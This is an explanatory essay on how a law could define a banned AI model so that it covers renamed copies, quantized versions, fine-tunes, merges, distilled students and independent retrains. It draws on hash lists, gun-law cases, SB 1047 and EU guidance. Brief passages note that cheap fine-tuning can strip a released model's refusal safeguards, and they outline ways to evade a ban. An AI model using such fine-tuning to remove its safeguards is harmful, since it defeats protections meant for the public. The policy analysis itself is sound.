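# How a law could define a prohibited AI model when the model can be modified, distilled or retrained

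## What a model is and how its abilities can be reproduced

A law that prohibits an AI model makes it illegal to train, hold, share or run a particular model, or any model of a certain kind. Suppose a legislature bans a model, M, and its developer takes it off the market. Then a model with a different name that can do what M did appears on a download site. It may be M's own file renamed, an altered copy of M, a smaller model trained on M's answers, or the result of a new training run by people who never used M. Whether the ban covers it depends on how the drafters defined M, and each obvious definition covers some of these cases but not others.

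Developers already rework lawful models this way on a large scale. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than two million. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced the site's download records and found a growing group of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage models that others built.

### What a model consists of

Nearly all current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The arithmetic depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To set them, a developer runs examples through the network, measures how far off the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats weights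 as one type of parameter, the wider term for the numbers a model learns from data, but people usually use the two words interchangeably.

Weights can't be used without an architecture, which specifies the kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect. The recipe is the data, code, settings and sequence of steps the developer used to produce the weights. The file is the weights as stored on a disk, so a developer who saves the same weights in two formats has two different files of the same model.

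*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, finding 83 definitions of an AI system but only 43 of an AI model. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. This definition includes adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a model without changing the original weights. It excludes the standing instructions and searchable databases that a company combines with a model, which are instead part of the system, the product that people use.

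A ban can restrict a system without changing the model behind it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then ran on. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban applied to the service, while the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model. They do not try to settle how much modification turns one model into another, which is the first question a ban on M would raise.

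### Counting training compute

The usual measure of how much training a model received is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: the individual additions and multiplications. For language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the network takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more per parameter.

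The estimate is rough but usable. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and got totals 12 to 20% higher than the estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, give the same formula and allow providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%.

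Two other complications affect the compute estimate more. The first is that in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026) counts only those. One of its examples, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all 400 billion parameters would give about thirty times as much. Two models of the same size on disk can thus differ greatly in training compute. The second is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass for generating each answer and another for checking it against a reference copy of the model, which brings the total closer to 10 operations per parameter per token than to 6.

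M is hypothetical and avoids both complications. It has 2 trillion parameters, all active for every token, and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (25 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the common 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 4 terabytes and fit on one hard disk.

### Seven successors of one model

The simplest successor is A, an exact copy, identical to M in every byte.

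B is a quantized copy. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, and at 4 bits M shrinks from 4 terabytes to 1. Almost every byte of the file changes, but the model's behaviour changes much less. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises work by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The models lost no measurable performance in an 8-bit floating-point format and 1 to 3% with 8-bit integers, and 4-bit versions were often competitive with 8-bit ones. But *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that most of the 4-bit methods it compared caused substantial drops on most tasks, though larger models held up better. M is larger than any model in either comparison, so B would probably keep most of M's abilities.

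B could match M on every benchmark and still differ measurably in the probabilities it assigns to each next token. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) treats keeping these probabilities and keeping benchmark scores as separate goals, and developers can keep the scores with fewer bits than the probabilities require.

C is a fine-tune, made by training M further on new data. This training starts from M's existing weights, so C begins with everything M had, and the new data changes it from there. The extra training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1% of M's total and enough to train on about 250 billion tokens, a lot for fine-tuning. A fine-tune does not have to add any skill. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns, for example, that people can use fine-tuning to get around the safeguards built into a released model.

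D is a merge. In the simplest kind, a developer averages the corresponding weights of models with the same architecture. M contributes one-fifth of each weight in D, and other models contribute the rest. The averaging requires no data and almost no computing, and it changes every weight at once. There is no easy way to tell from M's share of the weights how much of its ability D keeps, and the amount need not be one-fifth.

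E contains none of M's weights. It was made by distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, often using only the teacher's outputs. E has 8 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens of text that M generated. Training E took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about one six-thousandth of what M's training took. At 2 operations per parameter per token, M used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the text, some eighty times what E's training took. A student this small would normally keep only part of M's ability, but its weights fit in 16 gigabytes.

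Legal and technical terms for E could easily differ. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of altering a trained model. It classes a quantized copy as a modified derivative and a distilled student as a new, independent artifact. Ordinary technical usage also defines a derivative as a model that inherits weights, so E is M's student but not its derivative. A legislature worried about what E can do has no reason to treat this usage as binding.

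F and G come from independent retraining, which uses neither M's weights nor its outputs. F is a new run of M's published recipe. Training starts from random numbers, so F's weights differ from M's almost everywhere, but its abilities should be close to M's. G has a different design and happens to score the same as M on the same tests. An inspector who compared G with M would find that they share only their abilities.

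F takes as much compute as M did. G may take far less, because training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ FLOP a year later at the slowest of these rates, and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the fastest.

| Successor | M's weights | M's outputs | New training (FLOP) |
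| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, exact copy | all, unchanged | none | none |
| B, quantized copy | all, rounded | none | almost none |
| C, fine-tune | all, adjusted | none | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| D, merge | one-fifth of the mix | none | almost none |
| E, distilled student | none | one trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²², plus 4 × 10²⁴ to generate the text |
| F, new run of the recipe | none | none | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| G, different design | none | none | depends on the method |

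A drafter who wants to cover some or all of these has six kinds of test to choose from:

- File: is this the same file as the banned one?
- Descent: does the model inherit M's weights, or did someone train it on M's outputs?
- Design: does it have M's architecture, or come from M's recipe?
- Training compute: did its training take more than a fixed number of FLOP?
- Measured capability: does it score above a fixed level on specified tests?
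- Purpose: did someone make or adapt it for a forbidden use?

### Banning an object and banning an act

The legislature also has to decide what the offence is. It can ban the model itself, so that merely possessing it is illegal, as with some weapons, or it can ban training, distributing or using it.

This choice limits which tests are usable. Someone who trains a model knows how much compute was used and where the data came from, but someone who downloads E as a 16-gigabyte file knows neither. The downloader can work out the number of parameters from the file but not the number of training tokens, so they can't use the formula to calculate compute. A ban on possession therefore needs either a test that people can apply to the file itself or an allowance for holders who could not have known the model was prohibited.

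Barnett favours stopping training because containing a model afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, and most of these chips sit in relatively few large data centres. Running the finished model takes a cluster of only a few GPUs. The weights of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem because even a developer who had erased every copy might be unable to prove it. *Beyond the Binary* stresses that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them to the public.

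That is a good argument for acting before a dangerous model exists, but it helps less with M, which already exists. A ban on training could stop F and, with suitable wording, C and E. But making A only required copying a file, and making B and D only required rounding or averaging numbers, so a law has to cover possession, distribution or use to reach those three.

### Proposals and existing law

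Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have made some of the most detailed proposals for restricting AI development. Barnett cites national security and the risk of human extinction as reasons for restriction. Barnett is concerned with models that could do catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to build such models, and models that somebody could modify into either. Read literally, this definition includes a harmless model that somebody could fine-tune into a dangerous one, and Barnett concedes that the field does not yet know how to measure where such thresholds lie. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at the institute, draft a treaty that would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though they acknowledge that the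 political will for it is missing.

In December 2026, a general ban of this kind is still mostly a proposal. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models but does not prohibit them as a class. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires the provider to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. M's training compute was thirty times that threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but the duties apply to the company that puts M on the market, and none of them makes it an offence to have a copy. The United Kingdom's offence aimed at image generators made to produce child sexual abuse material is closer to a true ban, but much narrower.

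The Commission has nevertheless had to decide what counts as one model. In its guidelines, it notes that distillation, quantisation and merging make a model hard to delineate, and it adopts a broad definition. Whatever a provider makes from a model after the start of the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, counts as the same model. So if M's developer produces B, B is still M, but if someone else produces an identical file, its status depends on other rules. This distinction is reasonable for assigning duties to companies, but it would be strange in a ban, because the two files can do exactly the same harm.

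For high-risk AI systems, the Act also has a rule that a "substantial modification" creates a legally new system, which then needs a fresh assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) analyses this rule. A new system brings extra obligations, so a company gains by arguing that its modified product is still the old one. Under a ban on M, anyone caught with C or D would instead gain by arguing that it is a new model, and a prohibition that copied the Act's wording would give them that defence.

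## Banning a file: names and hashes

The narrowest way to define M is to put it on a list. A statute, or a schedule that a regulator updates, would give M's product name and version, or the hash of its file, and the offence would cover only what is on the list.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into one of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible 256-bit hashes, roughly at random. If a regulator listed a million hashes and inspectors checked a trillion unrelated files against them, the expected number of false matches would be 10⁶ × 10¹² / 10⁷⁷, or 10⁻⁵⁹. With older methods such as MD5, people can deliberately construct two files that share a hash, so the law would have to name a method that resists this.

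The same randomness makes the test brittle, because changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. Comparing two hashes therefore shows whether the files are identical but not whether they are similar. Developers usually store a model of M's size as hundreds of smaller files, and anyone who splits the same weights at different points gets files that match nothing on the list. Compressing the original files into an archive has the same effect.

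A drafter could fix the re-saving problem by hashing the weights in a fixed order instead of hashing the file. Any change to the weights would still change the hash, though. Quantization rounds nearly all of them, and a single step of ordinary fine-tuning can shift most of them. Someone who only wants to evade the list could flip the last bit of any one of M's 2 trillion weights, which allows 2 trillion variants that each have a new hash but in practice behave just like M.

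Of the seven successors, a hash list catches only A, though it catches A under any name, which a list of product names does not. A list of names might catch B if its maker uploaded it as "M, 4-bit", but it would also catch an unrelated model that happened to be called M. The regulator could add B's hash after finding a copy, but the holder could then make another version of B with a different hash in minutes. The hash also would not help the regulator find B, because somebody first has to work out by other means that an unfamiliar file came from M.

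The test still has practical advantages. A holder can check in advance whether a file is banned by running a free program and looking up the result. At a gigabyte per second, hashing all of M takes a little over an hour. A hosting site can check every upload automatically, and no expert has to testify about how similar two models are. Almost nobody would be accused over a model that was not on the list. A match proves only that a person has the file, not that they knew what it was.

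### How many versions there are

A list of original models would be short, but the models people make from them would be harder to list. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline open language models, the ones other developers build on.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) sorts 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the fine-tunes, so a regulator who listed only Granite and its direct children would have missed most of the family. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of the whole site, with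 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models.

Popular families are much larger. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year. Alibaba's own count for Qwen is more than 300,000, about twice as many (Fortune, 2026). Qwen includes more than 460 models, so Hugging Face's figure averages about 330 derivatives per model. That average is a better guide to how many derivatives a ban on one model would have to address, though a popular model would have many more.

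These are the derivatives that people uploaded to a public site and labelled. A ban would push uploads to places where nobody counts them. Labels are already incomplete. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, the page that describes a model. The site's data also often lacks details such as what a model derives from, which Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to record.

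Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and found only 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A hash list that kept up with the popular versions of M could therefore stop much casual use, though it would do very little to stop someone trying to get around it.

### Lists of named guns

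This argument has already come up in American gun law. The city of Columbus, Ohio, banned 34 rifles, 3 shotguns and 9 pistols by maker and model. It also banned other models by the same maker that had the same "action design" and only "slight modifications or enhancements". In *Springfield Armory, Inc. v. City of Columbus* (1994), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck the ban down as unconstitutionally vague. American courts void a law for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and judges no clear standard to apply. They apply this test more strictly when the penalties are criminal.

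The court asked whether Colt would be making a "slight" modification if it gave a rifle a 20-inch barrel instead of a 16-inch one, and a 20-round magazine instead of a 5-round one. The judges saw no reasoned basis for an answer. They thought the word "modifications" would have invalidated the clause even without "slight", because a gun is a modification of a listed gun only if somebody developed it from that gun, and buyers don't know a gun's design history. For example, Springfield's M1 and M1A rifles had actions much like that of the banned BM59, but they were legal because Springfield had not developed them from it. A buyer would have had to know the rifles' history to tell that they were legal.

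The court also objected to the list itself, because Columbus had banned the Colt AR-15 Sporter but left identical rifles from seven other makers on sale. The judges declined to remove only the "slight modifications" clause and keep the list, because makers could then have escaped the ban by renaming their guns. They recommended a general definition instead, such as Cleveland's, which covered semi-automatic rifles that accept magazines of 20 rounds or more.

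The point about design history applies directly to models, because someone who downloads C under a new name can't tell by looking at it that its training started from M. The court's remedy applies less well, because finding out what a model can do takes testing, whereas anyone can count the rounds in a magazine.

California kept its list of banned guns and won in court by changing who has to judge whether a gun is similar to a listed one. The sponsors of its 1989 assault weapons law had wanted a general definition, but the lower house would not pass one. The state's attorney general warned that makers could get around a list by renaming a gun or changing its looks. As a compromise, the legislature let the attorney general ask certain courts to add a gun to the list if it was a slightly changed copy of a listed gun, or a listed gun that had been redesigned, renamed or renumbered. The attorney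 general had to prove this to the court, and then had 90 days to publish the amended list.

In *Kasler v. Lockyer* (2000), the California Supreme Court upheld this arrangement. The court held that leaving identical guns off the list did not violate equal protection, because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time. The procedure did not violate the separation of powers either, because judges only reviewed what the attorney general proposed. On vagueness, the court distinguished California's law from Columbus's ordinance because in California the attorney general and a judge had to decide what "slight" meant, while an ordinary owner only had to read the list.

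*Kasler* left open what the law meant by a "series" of rifles. The law banned "all AK series" rifles, including other makers' models with only minor differences. In *Harrott v. County of Kings* (2001), a lawyer had accepted a gun collection as a fee, and a sheriff refused to hand over one of the rifles. The trial judge decided that the rifle belonged to the AK series. Experts for both sides had testified that it did not, because its markings matched none in the state's identification guide.

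The California Supreme Court held that a trial judge may not rule that a rifle belongs to a series until the attorney general has named it on the published list. Otherwise the same rifle could be legal in one county and a felony in the next, and owners who had checked the list could still face prosecution. For the two series in the law, the AK and the Colt AR-15, the attorney general could list a rifle without going to court first, though its owner could challenge the listing afterwards. Chief Justice Ronald George argued in dissent that the legislature had written "series" because makers kept issuing slightly different rifles under new names and nobody could compile a complete list. He said that requiring a complete list reopened the loophole the legislature had used the word to close.

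George's objection is stronger for models than it was for rifles. One person with a computer can make a new version of a model, and anyone can edit its name, whereas a new rifle needs a manufacturer and the state's guide identified it by the markings on the metal. At the 2026 rate, developers would upload between 16,000 and 19,000 new Qwen derivatives in the 90 days that California allowed for updating its list. California's arrangement does solve the problem of vagueness, and a regulator could copy it by applying a broader test in private and publishing the resulting hashes, but the delay in updating the list would remain.

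Publishing a list doesn't guarantee that people read it, either. *Harrott* quotes a state senate committee report on the first deadline for registering listed guns, which put non-compliance at 90%. The committee thought owners probably either hadn't known about the deadline or hadn't known their guns were on the list.

### Adding "any successor"

A drafter could try to avoid the delay by banning "M and any successor version". Members of Congress have tried several forms of this against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. Their measures apply to government systems and contractors, and none makes it an offence for a member of the public to have a copy.

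The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), a House bill, covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns. Congress Docket, a bill tracker, shows no action on the bill after the day it was introduced in February 2025.

Two other versions became law that December. Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 orders the Defense Department to remove "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the department. The section extends to companies that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. Section 6604 of the same act, which applies to the intelligence agencies' national security systems, covers "the DeepSeek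 application or any successor application or service" and does not tie the successor to any developer. Neither section defines "successor".

The word "successor" seems to add nothing to Section 1532, which already covers any AI that DeepSeek develops, including all its future models. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, and here that would mean stretching "successor" to cover models that other people make from DeepSeek's. But a successor must also be "developed by" DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek developed a model that an American company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. The law firm Freshfields expects potentially complex questions about how far the phrase reaches.

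Section 6604 leaves room for models made by others, but it bans an application. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, behind its own interface, could argue that it was not using the DeepSeek application.

Models pass from one company to another under new names. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot quotes. If Congress used the House bill's wording to ban Kimi, replacing High Flyer with Moonshot, the ban would not cover Composer 2, because its developer is Cursor.

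A ban on M with a clause of that kind would cover the next model from M's developer, even a harmless one, and would miss any of B to G that somebody else had made. Without the tie to a developer, "successor" probably covers B and C. It might cover D, which is one-fifth M, and E, which learned from M's outputs. It might even cover G, since a product that replaces another is its successor in one ordinary sense of the word. This uncertainty is acceptable in procurement because a contractor who is unsure can pick another model, and Section 1532 lets the Secretary of Defense grant waivers case by case. In a criminal law, "successor" would face the Sixth Circuit's objection to "modifications", because the sense that covers C also depends on a history that the holder can't see.

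Another bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, is closer to California's solution. According to ExecutiveGov, it would have a federal council identify AI from companies associated with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and publish a list that binds executive agencies. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton went further and urged the government, in a letter first shared with Semafor, to bar agencies and contractors from using any Chinese model. A ban by country needs no list of versions, but officials would still have to decide whether Composer 2, which an American company built on a Chinese model, is Chinese.

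## Banning what descends from the weights

A hash list fails as soon as somebody changes the file, and "successor" is too vague for a criminal law. A drafter can avoid both problems by defining a successor by where its weights came from. One model is the child of another if somebody computed its weights from the other's, by copying, rounding, adjusting or averaging them. A model descends from M if it is a child of M or of a descendant of M. Renaming the model or splitting its file differently doesn't change whether it descends from M.

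This definition covers A, B, C and D but not E, F or G, which contain none of M's weights.

A ban on the descendants of a model M also covers partial copies of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the computation that models use when they run, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can stay below a training-compute threshold, including by reusing components of existing models or expanding an existing model. A developer who built ten of M's layers into a larger network would have made a descendant of M.

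Adapters are harder to classify because an adapter is trained while attached to M, but its file contains none of M's weights. The adapter is useless without M, so a ban could treat M with its adapter as a descendant and exempt the adapter on its own.

The definition is precise, but it sets no point at which descent ends. Suppose someone merges D into a new model, with D contributing one-fifth of the mix, and others do the same with each result. After ten merges, M's share of the weights is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, but the model still counts as a descendant of M.

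Most people would say that M had ceased to exist by then, but it is hard to say when. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) concluded that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Similarly, someone can change every weight in a model without changing its behaviour. The legislature therefore has to decide at what point, if any, a model stops counting as a descendant of M.

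### The four kinds of derivative in SB 1047

California's legislature defined derivatives in some detail in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have regulated large models rather than prohibiting them as a class. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Most of these duties extended to derivatives, so developers would have had to consider what others might make from their models.

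A "covered model" was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. M would have qualified, assuming it cost that much. A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
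- a copy combined with other software

If heavier fine-tuning of a covered model used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, the result would have been a covered model in its own right, and whoever had fine-tuned it would have taken on a developer's duties. Further training could therefore change the model's label and make another person responsible, but it could not take the model outside the bill. A drafter of a ban would want to keep that feature.

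A is an unmodified copy. B fits the clause on other post-training modifications because quantization does not expose the model to new data, so it is not fine-tuning as the bill defined it.

On a literal reading, the bill does not count C as a derivative. The bill's thresholds imply a price of 33 cents to $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, so C's fine-tuning would have cost $1 million to $3 million, which is too little to meet the cost condition in the fine-tuning clause. C is also neither unmodified nor modified in a way "unrelated to fine-tuning". The same reading excludes other cheap fine-tunes, even though it includes an untouched copy.

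The attorney general, who would have enforced the bill, could have argued that C was a covered model because its weights took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting M's own run. But then every copy of M would be a covered model too, and the definition of a derivative would be redundant. A better argument relies on the clause on other software. Nobody can run a model without other software, so C would become a derivative whenever somebody ran it. A bare file of C's weights on a download site would still not count. The legislature can hardly have intended that exclusion, and anyone who borrows this definition should drop the $10 million condition.

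D probably also fits the clause on other software, because the bill elsewhere refers to "other software, including other models". It is less clear that a file that is one-fifth M is still "a copy" of M. Under the passage that mentions other models, harm from a covered model combined with other software did not count against the developer if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. So a merge could be a derivative however small M's share, but whether its harm counted against the developer would depend on what M had contributed.

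### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU has no comparable list of derivatives. The AI Act recognizes that modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but it doesn't specify when that happens, and Sun and colleagues warn that some modified models may go unregulated as a result. Under the guidelines of July 2025, the answer depends on who made the change. Anything M's own developer makes from M is still M.

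The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, had earlier proposed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that a provider's own modification could create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute at which the legal presumptions begin. That threshold was roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10²⁴ for the systemic-risk duties. M's developer could then have turned M into a new model by modifying it with about 1% of its original training compute. The Commission dropped the proposal, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the final threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original provider.

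An outsider becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For M, that threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 8.3 trillion tokens of further training. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models of all sizes equally, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

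C's maker used 1% of M's compute and B's maker almost none, so neither becomes a provider. But C's maker may not know how much compute M took. A modifier who can't find this out or estimate it has to use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. For M the fallback is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times lower than the threshold for a modifier who knows M's training compute. C's maker would have exceeded the fallback with 11% more training.

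The Commission expects few modifications at present to reach one third of the original model's training compute, but reinforcement learning could change that. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, which would be two-thirds as much as pre-training.

Passing the threshold does not mean that M has disappeared. The modifier takes on duties limited to the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and manage that risk. The one-third rule therefore allocates duties between companies. If a ban used the same rule to decide when a model no longer descends from M, heavy modification would release the model from the law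 instead of giving a second company duties for it.

The rule seems unchanged since 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports no change to the treatment of modified general-purpose models. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists the 10²⁵ threshold as in force, and the fallback value for M depends on that threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

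A separate passage on counting compute, paragraph 121, covers merges. Anyone who combines existing weights has to include the compute used to train them, and the Commission does not scale this by each model's share. D is one-fifth M, but its total includes all of M's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the compute used to train the other models. The total for the model that is one ten-millionth M would also include all of M's compute.

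Who is responsible for D is less clear, because the Commission's wording allows two readings. If only the averaging counts as the modification, D's maker used almost no compute and does not become a provider. If the compute behind the other merged models also counts, D's maker becomes a provider once that compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Chains of small changes

Suppose forty people fine-tune in turn, each starting from the previous person's model and using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as C's maker did. Together they use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 40% of M's training compute and enough to train on 10 trillion tokens. One person who did all of this would become a provider under the Commission's rule, but none of the forty does, because each used only 1% of M's training compute.

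The threshold rises along the chain if "the original model" means the model each person started from. The fortieth person starts from a model trained with a total of 4.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so their threshold is a third of that, or 1.39 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Commission could close this gap by adding up the steps. The thirty-fourth person would then push the total past one third and take on a provider's duties, although the previous thirty-three had done the same thing without taking them on. Someone would also need to keep a record of every step.

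Adding up the steps would have the opposite effect in a ban. Under the EU's rule, a long chain of steps can change a model a great deal without making anyone new responsible for it. Suppose a ban stopped covering M's descendants once a modification used one third of M's compute. If the ban looked at each step separately, small steps would never reach the threshold, and all forty people would hold a prohibited model. If it added the steps up, the thirty-fourth person would hold a legal one. A drafter who copied the EU's threshold would therefore have to decide separately whether to add up the steps.

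The amount of compute also says little about how far a model has moved. Twenty people could train a skill into the model and twenty could train it out again, and the total would still be 40%. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. A tester estimates the original model's level on each of several broad capabilities, does the same for the altered model, and adds up the differences:

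distance = |original₁ − altered₁| + |original₂ − altered₂| + …

They prefer the sum to the largest single difference because it adds up successive changes. If one person raises a model's reasoning score by 3 points and the next raises its knowledge score by 2, the sum is 5 but the largest difference is 3. If a later change undoes an earlier one, the distance falls again, as long as the tester compares each model with M and not with its immediate parent.

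Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. A bigger problem for a ban than choosing the threshold is that a sum over broad capabilities can hide a narrow one. They acknowledge that the measure is unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. If the legislature banned M because of one dangerous skill, a descendant could differ greatly from M in every other respect and still have that skill.

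Another method compares the banned model's answers with those of a suspected descendant, question by question. It can detect narrow changes if the tester picks the right questions. The score is based on the probability each model gives to every answer, and it subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. But two models can answer many questions differently and be equally dangerous, so a low score would not show that a descendant was safe.

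### When descent should end

If a ban covers every descendant of M, however remote, it will cover harmless models too. Someone could remove the knowledge that made M dangerous and train what was left into a translation tool, and the tool would still be banned, along with everything others built from it. A ban on IBM's Granite would have covered all 146 of its derivatives, regardless of what they could do. Such a ban also gives people no legal incentive to remove dangerous capabilities from a descendant, because the resulting model would still be illegal.

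People can get around a fixed cut-off by training up to it. If a model stopped counting as a descendant of M after extra training that used one third of M's compute, anyone able to use 10²⁶ FLOP could legally own a model with M's abilities, for a third of the compute that F takes. A developer could do all of that training and leave M practically unchanged by making each adjustment to the weights tiny. Lowering the cut-off would reduce the compute needed to evade the ban, while raising it would make it useless to nearly everyone with an honest reason to use it.

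A compute cut-off would also exempt the wrong models. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. If someone removed M's dangerous knowledge with a short round of training, they would stay far below the one-third cut-off and the model would still be prohibited. The ban would no longer apply if they instead spent 10²⁶ FLOP making M more dangerous.

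Hacker and Holweg, commenting on the AI Office's draft, also object to relying on compute alone, because even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. Altering the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests takes little compute. In their example, someone fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, and nobody would have to assess the result if only the original developer had duties. They would keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the change. A modifier who failed either test would normally become a provider.

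An unlimited descent rule covers C however small the change, so it needs a test of consequences only for exempting models. It would probably be better to have no automatic end to descent, and to let a regulator exempt a particular model when somebody proves that the dangerous ability is gone. This would protect the translation tool without setting a fixed amount of training that anyone could aim for to escape the ban.

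### Proof that an ability is gone

The Commission already has a procedure that a drafter could adapt. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes it has. The provider has to supply evidence such as benchmark results and details of the architecture and training data. Safeguards do not count, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider has to notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

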